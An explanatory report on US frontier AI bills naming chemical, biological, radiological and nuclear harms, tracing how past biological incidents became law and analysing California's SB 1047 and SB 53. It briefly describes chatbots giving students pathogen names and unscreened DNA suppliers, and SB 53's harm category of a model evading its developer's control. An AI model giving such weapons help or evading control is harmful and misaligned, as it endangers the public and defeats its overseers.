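# US frontier AI bills that name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and which of them a biological incident could carry into law

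## How an event turns a waiting bill into law

Since 2023, members of Congress and state legislators have written bills on frontier models, the most heavily trained general-purpose AI systems. The bills usually set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Many specifically name help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a harm. Some states have enacted theirs, while several federal bills are still waiting in Congress.

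If a biological incident involving AI happened soon, which existing text would Congress or a state use? A biological incident here means a deliberate or attempted release of a biological agent, including a plot that police stop before anyone is hurt. This question rests on the assumption that legislators in a hurry use an existing text instead of drafting a new one. Research on policymaking gives that assumption fair support, but it also gives reasons to expect that many such events lead to no law.

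The term CBRN comes from military and emergency planning. It replaced NBC, which covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, when planners added "radiological" for devices that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The four kinds of weapon have little in common technically. A nuclear bomb needs material that few states can produce, while some biological agents can multiply from a small amount. AI laws list them together because a single use of any of them could do harm on a very large scale, and because a lack of expert knowledge has been one of the obstacles for small groups that wanted them. A general-purpose model that answers technical questions might reduce that obstacle.

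### Three streams and a window

Governments face more problems than they can attend to. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, separates two resulting puzzles: why only some problems reach the agenda, and why legislators never adopt some of the policies that get there. The most widely used account of both is in the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people working on health and transportation policy.

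Kingdon borrowed his starting point from organization theory. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organizations in which problems, answers and participants move around separately, rather than people identifying a problem and then looking for an answer. Such organizations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer", as quoted on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page. Kingdon thought the federal government worked in much the same way, and he sorted its activity into three streams.

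The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe need action. A condition can enter this stream slowly, through an indicator such as a crime rate, or suddenly, through an event. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The political stream consists of election results, the national mood, and pressure from organized interests. Each stream moves largely on its own. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK*, which applies Kingdon's account, lists three things that must coincide: close attention to one way of defining the problem, a solution that is already technically and politically feasible, and policymakers with the motive and opportunity to choose it. Kingdon called this a policy window. In his account, major policy change is rare because it happens only while a window is open.

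Someone has to keep a proposal alive and attach it to a problem when the chance comes. Kingdon called advocates who do this policy entrepreneurs. A policy entrepreneur can work inside or outside government, and may be a senator, a committee aide, a pressure group or a company. After a disaster, their argument is fairly predictable. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes how advocates present the event as a policy failure and argue that their measure would have prevented it or made it less harmful.

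Policy windows do not stay open long. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes Kingdon's reasons for their closing: the problem appears to have been fixed, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. The first and last matter a good deal for AI. A legislature that passes a modest reporting rule after an incident may regard the subject as closed, leaving the more ambitious bill to wait for another occasion. If there are several rival drafts, legislators may spend the window choosing among them.

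Kingdon compared the policy stream, the collection of ideas available when a window opens, to the "primeval soup" in which biologists suppose that life began. Specialists float ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Members introduce bills with little hope of passing them, note the reactions, and reintroduce them in altered form. Most changes recombine old elements. Kingdon called this process "softening up" and wrote that it often takes years. A bill that fails one year can still help a later version, because by the time of an event the idea is familiar and its worst drafting mistakes are gone.

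Not every idea lasts. Kingdon identified criteria that a proposal has to meet if it is to survive the wait:

- Technical feasibility. Specialists must believe that the government could actually carry the proposal out. A duty to report incidents needs an office to receive the reports. A duty to obtain approval before releasing a model needs people who can test one, and a standard for them to test against.
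- Fit with prevailing values. The specialists who work on the subject have to find it acceptable in principle, including on matters such as how far the state should direct private research.
- Tolerable cost, both to the budget and to those whom the law would bind.
- Acceptance by the public and by politicians. Specialists try to anticipate this, and they drop ideas that they expect elected officials to refuse.

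These criteria tend to favor moderate bills over bold ones in ordinary times. An event can make the last two easier to meet, because a cost that looked excessive beforehand may look small next to the harm. It does much less for feasibility, because Congress can appropriate money for an agency quickly, but hiring experienced staff takes longer.

### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises and disasters but also symbols that suddenly catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. *During Disaster* (2021) calls his definition "imprecise, discursive, and inductive". In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed the term to a definition with several conditions that a researcher could test.

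The event is sudden, so neither advocates nor their opponents can plan around it. It is relatively rare, and Birkland has since suggested that events may stop focusing attention if they become frequent. It does harm or reveals possible greater harm in the future, so an attempt that failed or was stopped could in principle qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, on an identifiable place or on a community of interest, such as airline passengers. The public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

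The theory depends heavily on that last condition. Officials and industries who hear of a problem first can prepare an explanation, settle the matter among themselves, or keep it small. When everybody hears at once, they lose that head start, and groups that want change can press for it while established interests are still working out what happened. An airliner crash meets the condition easily, but a biological incident might not. People fall ill days after an exposure, investigators may take longer still to establish that someone released the agent on purpose, and evidence of an AI model's role could remain in a company's chat records for months. With a foiled plot, the police and perhaps the AI company would know well before the public did. Such an incident could still reach the agenda, but those who knew early would have had time to shape the account of it.

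Birkland calls an event that meets his conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell how much attention it will attract until afterwards. He has looked for effects over roughly the two years after an event. His work gives no general rate at which events lead to laws, and he concludes cautiously that an event does not guarantee a change of policy, or any change at all. It can break a deadlock or speed up a trend already under way. Slides from a 2005 lecture on his research, hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, show that the record is uneven even among large disasters. They list events that triggered policy change, including the 1994 Northridge earthquake, but leave out hurricanes because only one, Hurricane Andrew in 1992, had a comparable influence on state-level policy.

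Other researchers have reached similar or more skeptical results. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, a study across many countries, found that exposure to hazards such as floods and storms was not associated with better policy for reducing disaster risk. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood management, points out that reactions to a single event, such as the Fukushima nuclear accident, differed greatly from place to place, so the event's features alone cannot explain the outcome. Another reason to discount the famous successes is that, as Birkland concedes, scholars tend to study fields prone to disasters, and so partly choose their cases by the result.

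The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the standard example of an event that quickly led to legislation. The anthrax letters followed within weeks, and two shocks so close together looked more like a trend than one would have. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act that October. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the main laws had long been in force. Congress had therefore drawn on existing proposals before anyone had finished establishing the causes of the attacks.

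Birkland now argues that in the first weeks after a focusing event, people offer many competing explanations, each with its own remedy, and that the range narrows only as time passes. He once assumed that such an event clarifies what went wrong and so narrows the choice of remedies. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, the range of explanations in the press was a poor guide to the law that followed. People blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets, but Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, which were among the few things it had both the constitutional power and the political will to do.

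The same thing could easily happen after a biological incident involving AI. Some people would blame the model's developer. Others would blame the company that sold the DNA and call for gene synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA and the customers who place them. Others would blame a lax laboratory, a foreign government, or a public health service that noticed too late. Each explanation leads to a different bill, and only some of those bills concern AI.

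The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 is the more awkward precedent for a near-miss. It did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, so supporters of nuclear power could describe it to Congress as a success in which redundant safety systems had worked. The oil industry could not make that argument after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, with its pictures of oiled birds, and its representatives appeared before Congress less often than they had before the spill. An AI company whose filters had flagged a would-be attacker could make nearly the same argument as the nuclear industry, with some justification.

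Delay also helps groups that oppose a new law, because its supporters must act while attention is high. Opponents can call for careful study, warn against exploiting a tragedy, and wait. Birkland offers this as a hypothesis for later testing, in an unfinished conference paper, but it fits Kingdon's account of how windows close. It also explains why Congress's procedures matter so much, since most of them give someone a way to delay a bill.

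### The path of a bill

A member's staff draft a federal bill with help from the chamber's lawyers. The sponsor sometimes publishes a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing the bill. Only a sitting member can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee or committees that cover its subject. Most bills get no further. The committee chair decides whether to hold hearings and whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber.

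A bill next needs floor time. In the House, the majority's leaders control the schedule, and a simple majority can pass most bills. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill generally needs support from both parties, and a single senator can use up days that the leaders want for other business. Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

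Members introduce many thousands of bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred at most become law. Many of the proposals that succeed pass as part of a larger bill. The best bills to attach a proposal to are must-pass bills, which Congress feels bound to enact. These include the bills that fund the government and, above all, the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than sixty years. An attached proposal needs no floor time of its own, and a president who dislikes it would have to veto the whole bill to block it. However, committee leaders negotiate the final text, often in private, and can quietly add or drop provisions.

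Every bill that has not passed dies when the Congress ends, which for the current one, the 119th, is January 3, 2027. A sponsor can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number and starts again in committee. State bills follow a similar route, with the governor in place of the president. Most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which is one reason they can move faster, although many meet for only part of the year.

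### Five questions to ask of a draft

Put together, the theory and the procedure suggest what to look for in any text that might be waiting when an incident happens.

1. Is the text finished? A window may last weeks. A bill with definitions, penalties and a named agency can go to a vote in that time, and a set of principles cannot. Discussion drafts fall in between.

2. Does it address the harm as the public will describe it? This depends on the explanation that wins after the event, which may be about DNA suppliers or border security and have little to do with models. A bill can cover the incident perfectly well on a lawyer's reading and still look beside the point.

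3. Has it sponsors in both parties? The Senate's rules make this close to a requirement for a federal bill that travels alone. In a state where one party holds the legislature and the governor's office, it matters much less.

4. Is there a larger bill to carry it? Here timing is partly luck. An incident in the autumn, with the defense bill still under negotiation, offers a vehicle that an incident in February does not. Short provisions that fit the subject of the larger bill are also easier to attach than a whole new regulatory system.

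5. Who could stop it? The candidates include a committee chair, a bloc of 41 senators and the president, along with companies or states that object strongly enough to persuade one of them. States have a particular reason to object if the bill contains preemption, meaning that it would override their own laws on the same matter.

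## What earlier biological incidents carried into law

The United States has suffered few biological attacks, and Congress has reacted to them unevenly. Poisonings in 1984 made 751 people ill but led to no federal law, whereas Congress responded within a year to a 1995 mail order that hurt nobody by requiring new controls. Five cases between 1984 and 2014 provide a rough test of the assumption that legislators in a hurry adopt an existing text. Two are not biological incidents in the strict sense, because the attackers in Tokyo used a chemical and the events of 2014 were laboratory accidents. They are still useful comparisons because Congress treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject in the 1990s, and the accidents show what can happen when the executive branch can act alone.

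The months in the table run from the event to the president's signature, as dated in the U.S. Code (2010).

| Event | Harm | Text in existence beforehand | Bill that carried the response | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon restaurants, autumn 1984 | 751 ill, none dead | Lapsed proposals to ban biological weapons at home | None | No law |
| Larry Wayne Harris's order of plague bacteria, May 1995 | None | A 1990 ban on biological weapons, silent on sales | Antiterrorism act, April 24, 1996 | 11 months |
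| Sarin in the Tokyo subway, March 20, 1995 | 12 dead, 5,000 injured (1996 count) | A 1991 program to secure Soviet weapons | Defense authorization act, September 23, 1996 | 18 months |
| Anthrax letters, from September 18, 2001 | 22 ill, of whom 5 died | Acts of 1996 and 2000, and a Justice Department draft | USA PATRIOT Act, October 26, 2001; Bioterrorism Act, June 12, 2002 | 5 weeks; 9 months |
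| Federal laboratory accidents, summer 2014 | Dozens possibly exposed, none ill | Proposals for a single oversight body | None | No law |

### Oregon, 1984

Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had built a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, and wanted their candidates to win the county election of November 1984. A few of them planned to make other voters too ill to vote. In September and October they tested the method by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, the county seat. *Novel Dutch Self-Assessment Biosecurity Toolkit to Identify Biorisk Gaps* reports that they contaminated ten salad bars with bacteria they had ordered from a commercial supplier and cultured at the commune. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) calls it one of the largest bioterrorism incidents in US history.

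No federal law followed, most likely because nobody outside the commune knew there had been an attack. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene. The attack was discovered about a year later, after Rajneesh accused his own aides and investigators searched the commune's laboratory. By then the outbreak was over and the commune was collapsing. The case therefore did not meet Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of an event at almost the same time.

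Prosecutors also relied on an existing law, a federal statute against tampering with consumer products that Congress had passed in 1983 after somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The Reagan administration saw no need for a special law on biological weapons. *Bioterrorism*, a law review comment (Dagen, 2000), lists the statutes that the administration considered sufficient, including laws on arms exports, toxic substances and pesticides. None of them made it a crime for a private citizen to build a biological weapon, though the government could prosecute someone for murder if a biological weapon killed somebody.

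Congress closed that gap in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990), which the president signed 68 months after the poisonings. Its stated purpose was to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified in 1975. Dagen traces the idea to 1973, when the executive branch first asked Congress for such a law. Another attempt ran out of time in 1980. Because the idea predated the attack by more than ten years, the act should not be counted as a delayed response to Oregon.

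The act made it a crime to develop, transfer or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Biotechnology companies supported it but worried that researchers would have to prove their innocence. In response, the sponsors stated in the legislative record that they did not intend the act to cover legitimate science. The same concern came up with every later bill on pathogens.

### Plague by mail, 1995

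In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, faxed an order from Ohio for three vials of plague bacteria to the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland company that sold microbes to laboratories. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. A sales representative became suspicious when Harris telephoned to complain about slow delivery. Police and the FBI searched his home and found nearly a dozen rifles, smoke grenades and blasting caps. The vials were in the glove compartment of his car, still in their packaging. Harris said he needed the bacteria for research to counter an invasion of germ-carrying rats from Iraq.

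Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, told the Senate that even this charge depended on the false letterhead (Congressional Record, March 12, 1996). Federal law let anyone own plague bacteria unless prosecutors could show that the owner meant to use them as a weapon. Hatch also pointed out that the government regulated interstate shipments of plant and animal diseases more strictly than shipments of human diseases.

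When police found the vials, no bill on the sale of pathogens was ready. Two interagency groups took up the problem, and one made recommendations in July 1995. On March 6, 1996, however, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told Hatch's committee that it would need at least six more months to propose any rules. In response, three House members introduced the *Biological Weapons Enhanced Penalties Act of 1996* on March 7, and Hatch introduced S. 1606 with three Democrats and two other Republicans on March 12. The Justice Department had asked for the criminal provisions in S. 1606, so part of the bill came from officials who had worked on the subject for months.

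Hatch also had a larger bill to attach his proposal to. On April 19, 1995, a few weeks before Harris sent his fax, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. In June 1995 the Senate passed an antiterrorism bill, the *Comprehensive Terrorism Prevention Act of 1995*, which had a title on nuclear materials but no section controlling access to biological agents. The House passed its own version on March 14, 1996, two days after Hatch introduced S. 1606. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a final text, which completely replaced both versions, according to the conference report on S. 735. They included Hatch's proposal as section 511. President Clinton signed the act on April 24, 43 days after Hatch introduced his bill.

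Section 511 of *Public Law 104–132* (1996) repeats the findings of S. 1606 word for word, along with nearly all its changes to criminal law. Both required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to list agents that could pose "a severe threat to public health and safety" and to regulate their transfer. The main difference was the timetable. Hatch's bill allowed 360 days for final rules, with interim rules after 90. The enacted section dropped the interim rules and required final ones within 120 days. The department published the final rules in October 1996, about two months late, and they took effect on April 15, 1997.

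Official accounts differ on which event led to section 511. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* presents the section as a result of Harris's order. The National Select Agent Registry's *About Us*, an older page from the same program, mentions only the Oklahoma City bombing. Harris's order was the reason for the section, which became law through a bill that the bombing had made almost certain to pass. Without the bombing, Hatch would have needed floor time for a bill about a crime in which nobody was hurt, and it is hard to say whether he would have got it.

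Section 511 created the program that grew into today's Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates "select agents," the pathogens and toxins on a government list. At first, laboratories had to register with the CDC if they sent or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one. Anyone could still legally own one unless the government could prove bad intent. Dagen notes that salmonella was still not on the list in 1999, so the new rules would not have applied to the bacteria used in Oregon.

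### Tokyo and the defense bill

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. According to a speech in the Congressional Record of September 28, 1996, the attack killed 12 people and injured 5,000, and a mistake in the delivery system kept the number of deaths low. The group had also tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax. The attack led Congress to ask whether American police, firefighters and hospitals could cope with a similar one.

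Senator Sam Nunn held hearings on Aum Shinrikyo in the autumn of 1995. In June 1996, he and Senators Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici offered an amendment to the defense authorization bill. Strom Thurmond, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, supported it and said in the Congressional Record that it would "train and equip State and local authorities" to respond to attacks like Aum Shinrikyo's. On June 27, the Senate had set aside only ten minutes for the remaining debate, according to that day's Record. It approved the amendment, and the defense act became law on September 23.

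The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves 'Nunn-Lugar II' To Counter Domestic WMD Threats* (1996) used a nickname that refers to an earlier program. Nunn and Lugar had set up that program in 1991 to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and their new measure added to that work and created a domestic counterpart. The sponsors, the general idea and the name were therefore already established, but the part about American cities was new.

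Another provision of the same act had been proposed earlier. The Senate's antiterrorism bill of June 1995 included a section letting the Justice Department request military help in emergencies involving chemical or biological weapons. Negotiators left it out of the antiterrorism act of April 1996. Five months later, the defense act added a section on the same subject to the criminal code, according to a U.S. Code note on the act.

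The program gave money and training to local governments and placed no duties on any company. That probably made it easier to pass, since nobody had much reason to oppose it.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The Federal Select Agent Program puts the cost of cleaning up contaminated offices at more than $23 million.

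This time lawmakers had plenty of text to draw on. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives had already examined the gaps in the 1996 controls at a hearing in 1999. Dagen reports that the Justice Department was then finishing a draft that would punish hoaxes and the unauthorized possession or unsafe handling of dangerous agents. To justify it, the department could point to the number of cases involving biological agents that the FBI had opened, which rose from 22 in 1997 to 112 in 1998, with another 100 in the first five months of 1999, although many were false alarms. In Kingdon's terms, these figures were a clear indicator, and a proposal was ready to go with them. Congress still passed no possession offense in the two years before the letters.

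The USA PATRIOT Act became law on October 26, 2001, five weeks after the earliest anthrax letters. Congress moved that quickly mostly because of September 11. The administration sent Congress its antiterrorism proposals in September, before doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case in early October. Section 817 of the act made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify. It also barred certain people, including those with serious criminal records, from having select agents at all, with up to ten years in prison for violations. Section 817 defined those agents by referring to the list that the CDC had made under section 511, as an amendment note in the U.S. Code shows. Congress could write the ban in a few lines because the list already existed. Congress did not create a general federal offense for hoaxes until December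 2004.

The larger response, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act (usually called the Bioterrorism Act), took nine months and combined two older lines of legislation.

In October 2001 the House passed *HR 3160*, which would have amended section 511 so that laboratories had to register to possess an agent as well as to transfer one. The Senate's defense spending bill contained a similar text, according to debate records kept by FAS, a science policy organization. Neither attempt became law. In December the House passed the *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Response Act of 2001*, which moved the 1996 provisions into the main public health statute "with amendments" and led to the final act. Its clause on effective dates kept the old regulations in force by declaring that they now rested on the new law.

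Hatch's wording remains in law three decades after his bill. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* still requires the Secretary to list agents with the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The criteria, which also follow his closely, are the agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is, and whether vaccines and treatments exist. The 2002 act added toxins by name and built a much stricter system around the same list.

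The other line concerned hospitals and health departments. In June 2000 Senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy introduced the Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act (S. 2731). It became law that November as part of a bill that had begun as a measure on defibrillators in public buildings. The act authorized grants to state and local health agencies, improvements to the CDC's facilities, and joint planning for a bioterrorist attack, but Congress had appropriated little money for it by the time of the anthrax letters. In November 2001 Frist and Kennedy introduced a much larger Bioterrorism Preparedness Act, and the Senate based its version of the House bill on their work. The first title of the final act therefore amended and extended sections that the 2000 law had created. It expanded federal planning, renewed support for the CDC, and added a new program of grants to states.

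Of the laws in these cases, only the Bioterrorism Act was mainly about biological threats. Negotiators also used it to renew the fees that drug companies pay for the review of new medicines, which were due to expire that September. That gave members with no particular interest in bioterrorism a reason to want the bill passed.

The regulations took effect on February 7, 2003 and created the Federal Select Agent Program in its present form, run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture. The program's own history, Federal Select Agent Program (2023), describes the earlier CDC program as "more hands-off". The new program required security as well as safety measures, began active inspections, and had the FBI check everyone who wanted access. The number of registered organizations fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 234 at the end of 2022, while the number of approved individuals rose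 slightly. The program reports no confirmed theft from a registered organization since 2003, but thefts were rare before then too, so this is weak evidence that the rules prevented any.

Congress had again legislated before anyone knew who was responsible. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who was authorized to work with anthrax. He died before prosecutors could charge him. A later scientific review found that laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a ban on possession by convicted criminals would not have stopped him. Tighter security inside laboratories might have, but legislators in 2001 could not have known that.

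### Laboratory accidents, 2014

In June 2014 the CDC announced that one of its Atlanta laboratories had failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to colleagues working without full protection, and that dozens of staff might have been exposed. On July 1, workers clearing a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox virus that had been there since the 1950s. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild influenza sample with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Nobody fell ill in any of these accidents.

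The 2014 laboratory incidents had several features of a focusing event. They came close together, the press covered them heavily, and a House subcommittee held a hearing within weeks. Congress's auditors had already recommended, in 2009, that one federal body oversee all high-containment laboratories. But Congress passed no new biosafety statute. The CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, closed two laboratories and halted shipments from the agency's most secure ones. In August the White House asked agencies to review their stocks and procedures, and in October it paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

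These measures took weeks or months and required no votes. They were possible because the government owned the laboratories or paid for the research. They also made the problem look solved, which gave Congress a reason to move on. An administration could reverse such measures just as easily, and in 2017 the government replaced the funding pause with a review process.

### Which texts Congress reused

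The assumption about hurried legislators holds, but in a weaker form. After these incidents, Congress mostly extended statutes that were already in force. The 1996 act amended the criminal law of 1990, and the laws of 2001 and 2002 built on those of 1996 and 2000. None of the incidents led Congress to pass, unchanged, a complete biological bill written before the event. Extending a statute is natural under pressure because the statute already has definitions, an agency and a list, and officials have some idea of what has gone wrong with it.

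Congress treated the subject as settled for five years after passing Section 511, even though officials had described the law's gaps to it in detail. This supports the worry that a modest law will discourage further legislation. But Section 511 also made a rapid expansion possible after the anthrax letters. Both effects seem real, and which matters more depends on whether a second event occurs.

Biological provisions usually passed as part of larger bills. Section 511, the Nunn-Lugar-Domenici program and section 817 all did, and the unsuccessful attempt to use the defense spending bill shows that senators regarded the practice as normal. The exception was the Bioterrorism Act, which set up a full regulatory system across two departments and needed its own bill and a House-Senate conference that lasted into May 2002. The sponsors also held senior committee positions. Hatch chaired the committee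 responsible for the antiterrorism bill, Nunn was the senior Democrat on Armed Services, and Kennedy chaired the Senate health committee in 2001. A freshman senator with the same texts would probably have had less success.

### Whom the laws regulated

All the laws that followed these incidents dealt with dangerous materials, the people who handled them, or the people who would respond to an attack. Brickley writes in *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists* that the two laws passed after the anthrax letters "target laboratory operations". Hatch spoke about the rapid growth of gene technology, and his bill extended the definition of a biological agent to engineered products, but it placed no duties on the companies that sold the equipment and techniques. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill now before Congress on gene synthesis screening, is closer to these earlier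 laws than a bill on frontier models is.

These cases offer little guidance on what Congress does when a widely useful product contributes to an attack, because in none of them was such a product an obvious target for blame. The Oklahoma City bombing is a better comparison, since the bombers used ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertilizer. The Senate's 1995 bill called for a study of whether manufacturers could make such products inert and whether the government should control them. Congress did not order regulation of ammonium nitrate sales until December 2007, in a spending bill. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but had not completed them a decade later. Fertilizer, unlike plague bacteria, had a large industry and millions of customers behind it.

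The same Senate bill contained a ban on distributing information about explosives for a criminal purpose, which the 1996 act replaced with a study. In 1999 Congress passed a ban that covers both bombs and weapons of mass destruction. It applies only to a person who intends the information to help a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. It puts no duty on the companies whose services carry the instructions, and it ordinarily wouldn't cover a developer whose model answered an attacker's question.

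Five cases are far too few to estimate how often incidents produce laws, and they are not independent. The Tokyo attack, the Oklahoma City bombing and Harris's order happened within about ten weeks, and the same Congress dealt with all three. The anthrax letters came a week after the September 11 attacks. So both times Congress legislated on biological weapons after an incident, a larger attack had already made terrorism the main concern in Washington. The two events that stood alone, in Oregon and in the federal laboratories, produced no statute. An incident involving AI could easily happen without a larger shock around the same time, and the record contains no example of a federal law passed in that situation.

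## State laws that name CBRN weapons, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that name CBRN weapons, none of them in response to a biological incident. The laws share one definition of the harm, which California's legislators settled on in 2025 after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill. If states extend existing statutes, as Congress did in the 1990s, these laws are the most likely starting point for a state's response to an incident. Legislators could add tougher provisions from the vetoed bill.

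### SB 1047

California's legislature sent SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, to Governor Gavin Newsom at the end of August 2024. The bill passed the Senate 32–1 and the Assembly 48–15 (CalMatters, 2024), although eight of California's members of Congress had urged a veto. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of such models.

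The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) centered on "critical harm", and its list of critical harms began with the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". The bill didn't specify how many casualties that meant. Damage of $500 million could substitute for mass casualties only under the clauses on cyberattacks and on crimes committed by a model acting largely alone. A model also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

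The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, make sure it could be fully shut down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally except for training and evaluation. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

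Developers would also have had 72 hours to report any safety incident to the Attorney General. The theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a critical failure of safeguards would have counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat reserved for an expert in CBRN weapons, would have approved updates to the bill's thresholds.

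Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model was not used in a risky setting.

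The objection about small models is strong for chemical and biological weapons. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-discovery system so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had generated designs for 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Someone would still have had to make them, but the system was far too small for SB 1047 to cover. The objection probably does not explain the veto by itself, because a year later Newsom signed a bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That bill differed mainly in the duties it imposed and the amount of industry opposition it faced.

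Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions. His office said in a statement that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It also advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

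Wiener reworked his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report. The Senate passed an early version 37–0, and Newsom signed the final one on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Kingdon's term "softening up" describes the sequence well. Wiener kept the idea, dropped the parts that had met the most resistance, and returned with a text partly based on the work of the governor's own advisers.

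Legislators narrowed SB 53 again in the last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on September 11, lists the changes. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower section, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm.

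The committee had fairly thin evidence on biological weapons. It relied on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training questioned several chatbots for an hour. The students obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, descriptions of how to make them, and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The exercise had no comparison group limited to a search engine, so it could not measure marginal risk, which the governor's experts had told legislators to look for. Developers provided better evidence in 2025, when several companies reported that their newest models posed a higher risk of helping people with biological threats.

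### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". AGORA's full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size in a single incident through one of three kinds of conduct.

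The harm must include more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 applies the financial test to CBRN weapons too, so the cost of decontaminating a city could qualify even if few people fell ill.

All of this harm must come from one incident. The law does not define "incident" or specify whether several releases by the same person would count as one.

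In that incident the model must have done at least one of three things: provided "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law does not define "expert-level". According to the Assembly committee, each listed act would have required an expert's knowledge before frontier models existed. It gave the example that a search engine could direct a user to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide the user through making one. On that reading, the test is the quality of the help, regardless of the user's skill.

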